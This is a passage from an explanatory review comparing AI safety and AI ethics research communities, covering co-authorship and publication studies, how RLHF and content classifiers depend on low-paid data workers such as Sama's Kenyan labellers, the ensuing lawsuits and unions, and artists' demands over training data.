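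The real network has many authors like Maya. Roytburg and Miller left out everyone with a single paper, and 51% of the rest, as noted earlier, had used terms from both fields. They do not explain how they counted these mixed authors, but one can work it out. A pure safety author has no ethics term in any paper, and a pure ethics author has no safety term in any, so they cannot have written a paper together. Every link between the fields must therefore involve a mixed author, and homophily would have been 100% if Roytburg and Miller had dropped them. Their separate rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) are also consistent with the overall 83.1% only if there are exactly two groups. So they apparently assigned each mixed author to one camp. The 83.1% therefore cannot describe collaboration between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", as they say it does.

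The method also pushes homophily up, because the labels come from the same papers as the links. Two people who have only ever published together will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with 1,000 networks whose labels they had assigned at random, and the real one was far more divided. This rules out chance as the explanation, but not the similarity built in by the method, because the random labels are unrelated to what each person wrote.

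The labels are rough. Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so someone who studies how a bank explains its credit decisions may count as partly a safety researcher. In a trial on 225 papers, the safety list matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of papers on other subjects. The ethics list matched 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of papers on other subjects. A language model then removed almost half of the papers that the terms had found, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with more than nine in ten. But the model only filtered papers out of the study. Each remaining paper's field still depended on the terms, so the 51% figure is about as unreliable as the 83.1% figure.

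Roytburg and Miller also claim that the connection between the fields is fragile. In the invented network, every route from safety to ethics runs through Maya, and without her the fields would be disconnected. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the real fields. The table behind this claim covers authors, not papers. It shows that 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other pass through the best-connected 5% of people. When they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost any two groups in this network would depend on the same well-connected people, so we can learn little about safety and ethics in particular from this result.

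They add that the connection decays much faster than in the comparison networks once the busiest authors are removed, but their own table suggests the opposite. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5% still carried 50.8% of the routes, compared with 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% in a network with randomly rewired links.

The distances between researchers are more informative. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five co-authorship steps of each other. The figure would be 21.5% if the field labels were assigned at random, so the fields are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance. But the figure is 23.6% for two safety researchers and only 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so a typical ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics. This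 looks more like one fairly tight field and one scattered one, and is hard to reconcile with two closed camps.

Publication venues are better evidence of separation. Silva, writing with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, found 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences. Of these, 97.1% appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language technology, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. Ethics papers were less concentrated, with about two-thirds of the 4,226 appearing at the general conferences. Safety researchers can therefore hear plenty of ethics research at the conferences they usually attend, but they seldom present their work to an audience of ethics specialists.

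The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is trying to bring the two fields together with a conference for both. Roytburg and Miller published the final version of their paper in the conference's proceedings in July 2026. They note that even this conference's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### How each field treats the other

People can write separately and still take an interest in each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this in their 3,555 papers, half from ethics conferences and half from safety researchers. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly the authors discuss the other field's positions or the dispute itself. Integration is how far they bring the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes:

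| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In coexistence, authors take up both fields' concerns but avoid the points of dispute. For example, one team works on fairness and another on alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other. In critical bridging, authors state the disagreement and work on a common problem anyway. In confrontation, they address the other field's position in order to reject it.

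Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement, which totals 95.4%, as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the dispute, but their scores cannot show that anyone refused. Someone writing about mislabelled training data has little reason to discuss the dispute. Without the same count for two other neighbouring fields, it is unclear whether 95.4% is unusual. The fields look less separate by a less demanding measure, since about 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field at least once. By that measure, ethics researchers ignore the other field more than safety researchers do.

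Ethics papers were also more than four times as likely to be labelled confrontational, though this reflects only 26 papers against 6, out of more than 1,700 in each field. The label is too harsh for some of these papers because it covers polite, well-founded rejections as well as insults. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples include Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL, which attacks the other side's intellectual origins, but also *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which makes a careful argument about products that do not work.

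To check how far the language model's judgements could be trusted, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were no longer independent of the model's.

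Their check covered all 172 papers that the model had at first placed in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the many it had called disengaged. If the model misclassified 2% of the disengaged papers, about 67 more papers would belong in the rare modes, which is more than the total number of bridging papers. An error of that size would not change the broad result that few researchers write about the dispute at length, but it might change the exact split between 72, 59 and 32.

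### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by subject, this time by hand, and found a good deal of common ground. Researchers in both fields want to know why a model produces the answer it does. Ethics researchers mostly want an explanation that helps the person affected, such as someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. Safety researchers more often look inside the model to monitor or control its behaviour. Both groups also worry about what happens when a model is given data unlike the data it learned from. Ethics researchers fear that a system that was fair in one place will become unfair in another, while safety researchers fear that it will stop working properly.

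The two fields make nearly the same complaint about tests of AI models, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of whether AI could cause human extinction. One ethics paper objects that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. A safety paper warns that a probe meant to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true may only be detecting whether the sentence contains the word "not".

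Papers whose authors engage closely with the other field are more often about values. About three in ten of the bridging and confrontation papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. Some authors use a safety method to give a model better values, while others ask whose values those are and whether anyone can combine the values of people who disagree. Technical work on robustness, which means keeping a model reliable under attack or in unusual conditions, makes up a fifth of the disengaged papers but none of the bridging or confrontation papers.

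The two fields may be becoming more similar. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts by year and found that safety and ethics papers were growing more alike, mainly because the safety papers were changing. They add that AI writing tools may be part of the cause, since these make everyone's prose more similar.

Papers are an incomplete record of a research community, especially in AI safety, so Silva and Oduro also rely on *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, a 2023 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues describe safety researchers as an epistemic community, a group of people who share beliefs about a problem and about what counts as knowledge of it. In their account, the group is held together by a concern with catastrophic and long-term risk, common methods and overlapping sources of funding. The community grew up mostly outside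 universities and has its own vocabulary and literature.

Co-authorship may understate how closely safety researchers are connected, because two people can belong to this community for years, read the same forum posts and take grants from the same funder without ever writing a paper together. It could also miss their friendly contacts with people in ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that there is little comparable research on AI ethics, so the habits and loyalties of safety researchers are easier to describe than those of ethics researchers.

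Ahmed and colleagues also observed that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines the word. Silva and Oduro set out to test what this implies for Black people.

### Whose harms?

Silva and Oduro start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats white, well-off men as if they represented all of humanity. They suspected that AI safety researchers do something similar when they decide which harms are catastrophes and which are merely bias. They said in advance what results would prove them wrong, such as finding that research on race had grown alongside safety research at the general conferences.

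Among 69,290 papers sorted by a language model, those on safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025. The number of ethics papers still rose from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences grew, so there is no sign in these figures that safety crowded ethics out.

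Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers, so this rise was not mainly in research on the end of the world. Just 28 papers, or 1.3%, covered control of untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Such research may come out mostly as preprints and company reports, which Silva and Oduro did not collect. Still, a typical safety paper at a leading conference is about making language models behave as intended, which many people who have never heard of longtermism would consider ordinary engineering.

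Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only in passing. None named Black communities. Across both fields, 254 papers dealt seriously with race, and only three of those described the harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of the papers in the collection.

The finding that race research falls under ethics is "partly true by construction", as Silva and Oduro concede. Under their narrow definition of safety, a paper about social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless its authors treat the bias mainly as a problem of frontier safety. Silva and Oduro chose this definition because they think it now determines which risks companies act on.

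They offer three further measures as independent of the labels. The first, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on them, because if a rule moves papers on racial bias into ethics, the papers left in safety will hardly mention race. The second, the vocabulary of the papers, is better, although a person writing for a fairness conference will naturally use the language of fairness. The third, the place of publication, does not depend on the labels. It shows that researchers take their work on race to the ethics conferences, but not whether safety researchers rejected that work or were never offered it.

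One simpler reason safety papers rarely discuss race is that few of them (246, or 11%) mention harm to people at all. If those 246 had discussed race substantively as often as ethics papers that mention harm, about 19 would have done so, but only two did. Race is therefore rarer than the shortage of papers on harm to people would explain, though the sorting rule could account for much of the gap. Showing that the division between the fields follows race in particular would also require knowing how often safety papers mention children, women or old people.

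The most telling evidence comes from a handful of papers about safety's own tools. Researchers found that methods for making language models less toxic, hate speech filters, and alignment training can harm Black and other minority users, especially people who write in African American English. A filter meant to protect people then treats the way some of them speak as offensive. These safeguards failed, yet the researchers presented the problem as one of ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came across the same problem and want the two fields to study together how their safeguards interfere with each other.

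The methods of the two fields differ as much as their subjects. One paper can use several of the methods that Silva and Oduro counted:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of a model's inner workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies with people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

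Ethics researchers deal more directly with the people affected, but less often than their field's reputation suggests. Only one in ten ethics papers involves a study with people, and more than two-thirds rely on automated scores. Black communities are named in the abstracts of 77 ethics papers, or 1.8%, and more than half of the papers on race refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities". Silva and Oduro acknowledge that ethics research has flaws, and that naming a community in a paper does not necessarily help it.

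A second language model repeated the labelling and agreed closely with the study's race labels, with a kappa of 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities. The models agreed less on whether a paper belonged to its field (kappa 0.46), so the totals are less certain than the pattern. One of the two researchers settled the 131 cases in which the models disagreed and sided with the study's labels in 96. That check could not catch mistakes that both models made.

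### What companies promise to watch for

Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety partly from the documents that leading AI companies publish under names such as "frontier safety framework" or "responsible scaling policy". Such a framework might require a company to protect a model better against theft, or hold back its release, if tests showed that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Companies write these documents themselves, without consulting the public.

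Most frameworks leave out discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions: the NVIDIA framework described earlier and one from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere's framework covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes.

Companies usually list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control for a practical reason. A threshold suits an ability that a model either has or lacks, and that becomes dangerous once it appears. Models of every size discriminate to some degree, so a company would have to decide how much discrimination is too much. But regulators and courts make such decisions about employers, and an error rate for each group is easier to measure than a tendency to escape human control. The difficulty of setting a threshold helps explain why companies started with weapons, but is a weaker explanation for why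 most of them stopped there. A company may also test for bias during ordinary product development, but the framework is where it commits in advance to act on what it finds.

Silva and Oduro also argue that the frameworks determine which tests get built, and that the tests then influence which research gets funded and published. Their figures give this little support, since they include only 28 papers on the dangers the frameworks list, far fewer than one would expect if the frameworks steered academic research. The frameworks may well have a strong influence inside companies and government institutes, where much of the relevant testing probably takes place, but a count of conference papers would not capture that.

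### Data workers and artists in the literature

Few AI ethics papers focus on the people who label data or the people whose pictures and books train the models. In Silva and Oduro's collection of 4,226 ethics papers, 58 (1.4%) were mainly about labour and data work, and another 190 (4.5%) were mainly about copyright, consent and the origin of data. Only some of those 190 concern artists and writers, since consent also matters to people whose medical records or photographs end up in a data set. By comparison, 949 papers were mainly about privacy and 1,778 about fairness and discrimination.

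Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count is lower still. They assigned each paper up to three risks, and recorded violations of copyright and other intellectual property 16 times, compared with 843 times for bias in automated decisions. They did include a category for the abuse of crowdworkers and data labour. It covers more than people who label data, since their randomly chosen example is a paper about voice work.

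The safety literature is harder to check, because Silva and Oduro's list of 19 safety subjects has no entry for labour or copyright. A safety paper about the pay of people who rate chatbot answers would have been filed under another heading. There cannot be many such papers, because only about 24 safety papers reported any study with people, while 398 were mainly about alignment training, the family of methods that includes RLHF. Roytburg and Miller's search terms are split in the same way, with "labor rights", "worker surveillance" and "copyright" on their ethics list and "human feedback" on their safety list.

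## What do data workers ask for, and how does AI safety depend on them?

One person can belong on both of those lists. Someone in Nairobi who compares chatbot answers while software tracks her speed supplies "human feedback" and works under "worker surveillance". The chatbot filters and refusals that companies present as safety features depend on work like hers.

### From a worker's judgement to a chatbot's behaviour

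Suppose a company wants a filter that catches threats of violence. Workers read thousands of passages and label each one as a threat or not, following written instructions. Engineers then train a program, called a classifier, until its labels match the workers' as closely as possible. The classifier can then sort text that no person has read. The company can use it to block a chatbot's answer before it reaches the user, or to remove threats from the text it uses to train its next model.

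Content moderation is a similar job on a live platform. A moderator looks at a post that users or software have flagged and decides whether it breaks the rules. The decision protects users straight away, and the platform can also keep it as a label for training its classifiers.

RLHF uses comparisons, usually in four steps:

1. Workers write good answers to sample questions, and engineers train a language model to imitate them.
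2. The model produces several new answers to the same question, and workers choose the best or rank them all.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, with higher scores for the kind of answer that workers preferred.
4. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier self, so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well.

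The third step normally uses a formula to predict workers' choices. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B has the score *b*, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 95% if A leads by three. Engineers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the workers' actual choices.

Chatbots learn to refuse requests through the same process. When a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email, workers prefer a polite refusal over usable instructions. Such refusals then earn high scores, and the chatbot learns to refuse similar requests that no worker has seen. OpenAI used this method, with about 40 contractors, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

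Working conditions can affect what the reward model learns. Suppose, using invented figures, that attentive workers prefer the refusal 95% of the time, so the model learns to score it about 2.9 points higher. If workers on an impossible quota pick at random 30% of the time, they choose the refusal only 81.5% of the time, and the gap falls to about 1.5 points. Companies guard against this by comparing workers with one another and dropping the careless ones, which improves the data but also gives workers a reason to fear losing their accounts.

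### What Sama's workers did for OpenAI

The best-documented case concerns a filter, not RLHF. For TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), Billy Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers who asked not to be named. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco company that advertised itself as an "ethical AI" firm and had staff in Kenya, Uganda and India.

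Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of pieces of text, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in detail. The workers read and labelled them so that OpenAI could train a classifier to detect such text. TIME reported that OpenAI meant to build the classifier into ChatGPT to check answers before users saw them, and that it could also use the classifier to remove such text from the training data of later models.

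OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, according to Business Today. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama also had to cover tax, offices and supervisors from the rest, so it was not all profit. Sama said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, which would be 30% of the rate, but it did not say which jobs paid that much.

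On any of these figures, the wages were a small expense. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours of work, for which workers on $2 an hour would have taken home $32,000 in total. OpenAI could have doubled their pay for about another $32,000, plus tax. By the time the investigation appeared, investors were discussing a price of $29 billion for the company.

Sama has also said, in defence of its content moderation work, that it paid four times the local minimum wage. Kenya has different minimum wages for different jobs, and the one for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. Sama's claim can therefore be true only if it used a much lower minimum or counted benefits as pay.

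How much the workers read is also disputed. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) gives both sides' figures from the investigation. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama said 70. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the project, remembers up to 700. Over a nine-hour shift, that allows nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 a day, about two minutes at 250, and 46 seconds at 700. The passages varied greatly in length, which may explain some of the tenfold difference, but not all of it.

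One worker told TIME that he kept having visions after reading about a man who had sex with a dog in front of a child. Okinyi describes longer-lasting damage in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ChatGPT content moderators decry toll of AI model training*. He began to avoid people after reading about rapists. His pregnant wife told him he had changed, and left him.

Sama said that its workers could see licensed therapists at any time. The four workers Perrigo interviewed said that sessions were rare and unhelpful, because managers wanted more output. OpenAI replied that it had set no targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Allwork.Space's *Graphic Content and Exploitive Wages* (2023) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling the classifying and filtering of harmful material "a necessary step" towards tools that can detect it. That is probably true, and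 the workers, who objected to their conditions, seem to have accepted it.

According to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, Sama began a trial of a second project for OpenAI, labelling images, some of them illegal in the United States. OpenAI said it had never wanted the worst category of images and blamed a misunderstanding. In February 2022 Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama said the images were the reason, while managers told workers that bad publicity about its moderation work for Facebook had played a part.

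When Sama ended the harmful work, most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to jobs without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit material, and the others lost their jobs. The bonus had added 41% to a junior worker's basic salary of about $170 a month. One employee told managers that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

### The courts, the layoffs and the end of Sama

In July 2023 Okinyi and three other former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate how contractors treat people who review material for AI companies. *Incident 450* in the AI Incident Database lists the petition as the last event in the case. The main legal dispute is over Facebook, for which Sama moderated posts from across Africa between 2019 and 2023. The workers in that dispute did a different job from Okinyi's, but for the same contractor and with similar complaints.

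Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. He says Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. In 2023 about 185 other moderators sued after losing their jobs. They say the next contractor, Majorel, refused to consider them because they were on a blacklist. Settlement talks with Meta failed that October.

Meta argued that nobody could sue it in Kenya because it had no operations there and did not employ the moderators. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed in September 2024 and let both cases go ahead, though the court refused to make the companies pay salaries in the meantime. The ruling is the workers' most important legal success so far. If it stands, a technology company can't avoid the Kenyan courts simply by hiring a contractor.

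The moderators also have medical evidence from Ian Kanyanya, a Nairobi psychiatrist who examined 144 of them and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, in most cases severe. Their lawyers filed his reports in December 2024. The reports are much better evidence than a handful of interviews, but they can't show how common the illness is among moderators in general, because the people who join a lawsuit and volunteer for an examination may be the worst affected.

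No court has yet decided whether the companies broke the law. In the spring of 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. This was a procedural step, though allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* treated it as a victory. In the same article, one of the moderators said that they were still receiving no mental health care and that most of them were getting worse. The claims were still unproven when the case returned to court on 19 October, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). A further 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

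Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 but kept labelling data for Meta, including footage from Meta's camera glasses. Swedish and Kenyan journalists found that annotators in Nairobi had to watch footage of wearers' bathroom visits, sex, and bank cards. Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation on 31 March 2026, and about two weeks later Meta's decision to end the contract became public. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) suggests that Meta was distancing itself from the scandal, but offers only the timing as evidence.

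Sama then announced that it would lay off 1,108 people. According to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), the moderators were by then claiming $1.6 billion. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) treats the layoffs, which resulted from one client's decision, as an example of how Kenya's whole outsourcing trade depends on a few large American clients. The Kenyan government had promoted the trade as a source of jobs for young people.

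*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was closing and selling its assets. In a letter to its creditors, the company blamed the lawsuits. The lost Meta contract must have mattered too. Liquidation makes it harder for the moderators to collect anything from Sama, so the ruling that allows them to sue Meta has become more important. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) shows that they were still pressing Meta to accept responsibility a week later.

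Some people will take the closure as proof that lawsuits destroy the jobs they are supposed to improve. Sama gave many people their first office job, and it claimed that it had lifted 50,000 people out of poverty and that its workers' incomes quadrupled after four years. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) asks whether incomes did quadruple, given that Sama wanted workers to leave within two years. A claim about the fourth year would then depend largely on what people earned elsewhere, which Sama's payroll wouldn't include.

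### What data workers say and ask for

Journalists and lawyers told most of this story, with workers as witnesses. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin launched in July 2024, lets workers do the research. Its leader, the sociologist Milagros Miceli, had spent years collecting other people's stories and wanted the people being studied to do the research themselves. She recalls in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* young people in the slums of Buenos Aires who labelled data, and Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite pictures for drones.

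The project is modelled on a long questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote in 1880 so that French workers could describe their own conditions. Workers join as "community researchers", decide which problem in their workplace to investigate, and choose the form, which may be an essay, a podcast, a comic or a film. Kauffman, Salim Wagner and colleagues explain in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that the workers also help to interpret the results. Gebru is a co-author of the paper, and the project puts into practice what she and her colleagues demanded in 2023.

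Workers in several countries reported psychological, physical and sexual abuse, and described how they had resisted it and tried to form unions. Some of this would not appear on a payslip, and workers may tell a colleague what they would hide from a visiting academic. Because each inquiry is one person's account of one workplace, the inquiries together show that certain abuses occur and how they happen, but not how many workers suffer them.

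Richard Mathenge's documentary *Data Workers Organizing* traces the African Content Moderators Union, which he helped to found, back to conditions at Sama. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) follows moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT who were organising in Nairobi that year. One of them, whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, had taught science to university students before he joined Sama, and within weeks of starting there he was seeing his friends' faces in the shadows.

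Labellers have organised separately, since many of them work from home through online platforms. Joan Kinyua lost her income in late 2023 when a platform suspended her account without warning. She appealed and got only automatic replies. "You don't even know who you're working for," she says in El Periódico's *Joan Kinyua, antigua anotadora de datos* (2026). In February 2025 she and others founded the Data Labelers Association. It had 339 members after a week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and about 1,100 by July 2026.

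The association's secretary general, who gives his surname as Asia, used to play an AI companion in sexual chats, typing replies that were sold as AI. He says in 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress and could no longer have sex with his wife.

Moderators also have an international body. On 30 April 2025 unions from nine countries, among them Kenya, Ghana, Turkey, Poland, Colombia and the Philippines, launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi. UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025) names living wages, safe conditions and union representation as its aims. In June 2026 the Data Labelers Association and six other African labour organisations took a longer list to the International Labour Organization's conference in Geneva and asked for a binding convention. Most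 of the demands in the table come from these groups:

| Subject | What the workers' organisations want |
|---|---|
| Pay | A living wage, full pay for all hours worked, money for expenses, and no sign-up fees |
| Mental health | Proper care and common safety standards, which the moderators' unions ratified in 2025 |
| Contracts | Employee status, longer contracts, sick leave and maternity leave |
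| Accounts and ratings | Protection from unexplained suspensions and from opaque rating systems |
| Hours | Time off without a penalty from the algorithm |
| Organising | The right to form a union, protection for whistleblowers, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements |
| Personal data | Extra pay if a company uses workers' own data to train AI |
| Disputes | A hearing in the country where the work takes place |

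HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) explains that the last demand responds to contracts that make Kenyan workers take complaints about a job in Nairobi to places like the Netherlands. Factory workers in richer countries won nearly all the others long ago. Kinyua says the workers are not asking for anything extraordinary. None of the demands requires a view on superintelligence, and most would be worth meeting whether AI turns out to be powerful or useless.

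Many of the demands concern the technology companies as much as the contractors. *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), by Fairwork, an Oxford project that rates employers, explains why. Outsourcing firms compete for contracts and must deliver a lot quickly or lose the client, so a contractor that raises pay or lowers quotas on its own may go out of business. Fairwork wrote this after the death of Olubunmi, a Nigerian who moderated TikTok videos for another contractor in Kenya.

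So far the workers have won little outside the courts. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* reports that CloudFactory, a labelling company, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. This is progress only because the earlier contracts were even shorter. The Data Labelers Association has been drafting a code of conduct for employers, and WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* names the Kenyan labour ministry as a partner. But Kinyua said in July 2026 that the association had not had a single meaningful meeting with the government. Perhaps junior officials helped with the draft but ministers did not meet the association.

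The law has changed faster in Europe. European Union member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat many platform workers as employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The rules apply only to work done in the Union, so they don't cover a labeller in Nairobi, and a platform that finds them expensive can send more of its work abroad.

### Sparing workers, or replacing them

The Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes OpenAI, acknowledged that data workers play a "foundational role" and that research had revealed their "precarious working conditions" (quoted in TIME, 2023). It also wrote guidelines for companies that buy data work, which recommend pay above the local living wage, a trial run before a project starts, clear instructions, and a way for workers to raise problems. DeepMind announced in 2022 that it had adopted the guidelines. This commitment is voluntary,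 and DeepMind itself judges whether it has kept it.

Safety researchers have addressed data workers' conditions at least when their own experiments required it. When Anthropic hired crowdworkers in 2022 to provoke its models into harmful answers, its researchers warned them about the content, let them avoid topics they found upsetting, and surveyed them about their well-being. Beyond such experiments, safety researchers seem to have written little about raters' conditions, at least in conference papers.

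Anthropic has gone furthest in removing people from the unpleasant part of the work. In a method it calls constitutional AI, people write a list of principles. A model answers a harmful request, then uses a principle to criticise and rewrite its answer. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and engineers train the reward model on these choices instead of workers' choices. In 2023 Anthropic listed protecting workers among its reasons, along with cost and speed, because people who give feedback may have to deal with disturbing output.

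The workers' organisations have not asked companies to abolish the job, although Okinyi's account makes the appeal of doing so clear. When Sama's contract with OpenAI ended, the job disappeared and nothing replaced it. Automation may also fail to protect the moderators who remain. According to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain*, AI increases the burden on moderators. One likely reason is that software handles the easy cases and leaves people to spend their shifts on the worst ones.

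The dilemma is partly about money, and the sums are small. Three dozen workers earning $240 a month, including basic salary and bonus, together make about $104,000 a year. A company that replaces them with a model could easily afford to give them all a year's wages and counselling, but it is unclear whether any company would do so without a law or a union agreement. Both the work and its automation have left people worse off when the client could leave without any obligation to the workers, though neither has to.

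There is also a safety argument for keeping people involved. When one model judges another, the two may share blind spots that nobody will notice unless a person checks. This is a reason to keep human judgement in general, but not to keep any particular job in Nairobi. As models improve, laypeople find many of their mistakes harder to spot, so companies increasingly want doctors, lawyers and programmers as raters. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Mercor, which recruits such specialists, was then paying them around $85 an hour on average, more than 40 times what Sama's best-paid workers on the OpenAI project took home.

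Some difference in pay is to be expected, because specialists need years of training and many live in expensive countries. But the comparison shows that AI companies will pay well for human feedback when the people who give it have other choices. Sama's workers had few other choices, even though OpenAI called their work necessary.

The less specialised work also continues. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people still read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. Users also have an interest in these workers' conditions, because a worker with a secure contract and someone to complain to is more likely to report that a company is showing her things she should not see.

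## What do artists and writers want, and where do they part from AI safety?

AI companies hire data workers for little pay, but most of the artists and writers whose work trained the same models found out afterwards and received nothing. Their organisations usually ask for consent, credit and compensation when a company uses someone's work.

### The harms behind the demands

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. If an illustrator's name appears in enough captions, anyone can type it and get a new picture in her style within seconds. Wakelee-Lynch (2023), in *AI's Impact on Artists*, gives the example of Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco illustrator who found users of such programs copying her work. Midjourney, which sells a popular generator, had a "style list" of 4,700 artists whose names worked this way, according to *Stability midjourney artist lawsuit copyright trademark claims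 approved*. The artists say nobody asked their permission. Copyright protects particular pictures but generally not styles, so Ortiz may have no claim against a user who only imitates her style. This is one reason artists' lawyers focus on what companies copied for training.

Actors face something closer to impersonation. With enough footage or recordings, a producer can make a digital replica, a computer-generated double that looks or sounds like the performer, and use it for work the performer would otherwise have done.

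Gebru and other researchers at DAIR took up the illustrators' case in *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023), which they wrote with working artists and academics from other institutions. The paper reviews damage to reputations, lost income, plagiarism and copyright infringement, but it doesn't reject image generators altogether. It calls for laws that would make companies disclose their training data, and for tools that help artists keep their work out of it.

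There is fair evidence that some people have lost commissions to AI, but no good figure for how much income artists have lost in total. When Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in January 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work had more reason to answer, and an illustrator who doesn't get a commission may never learn whether the client used AI instead. The survey is also nearly three years old, and the generators have improved a great deal since. Work in Hollywood has shrunk, but TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* links this to the 2023 writers' strike, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA) blames a general contraction of the industry.

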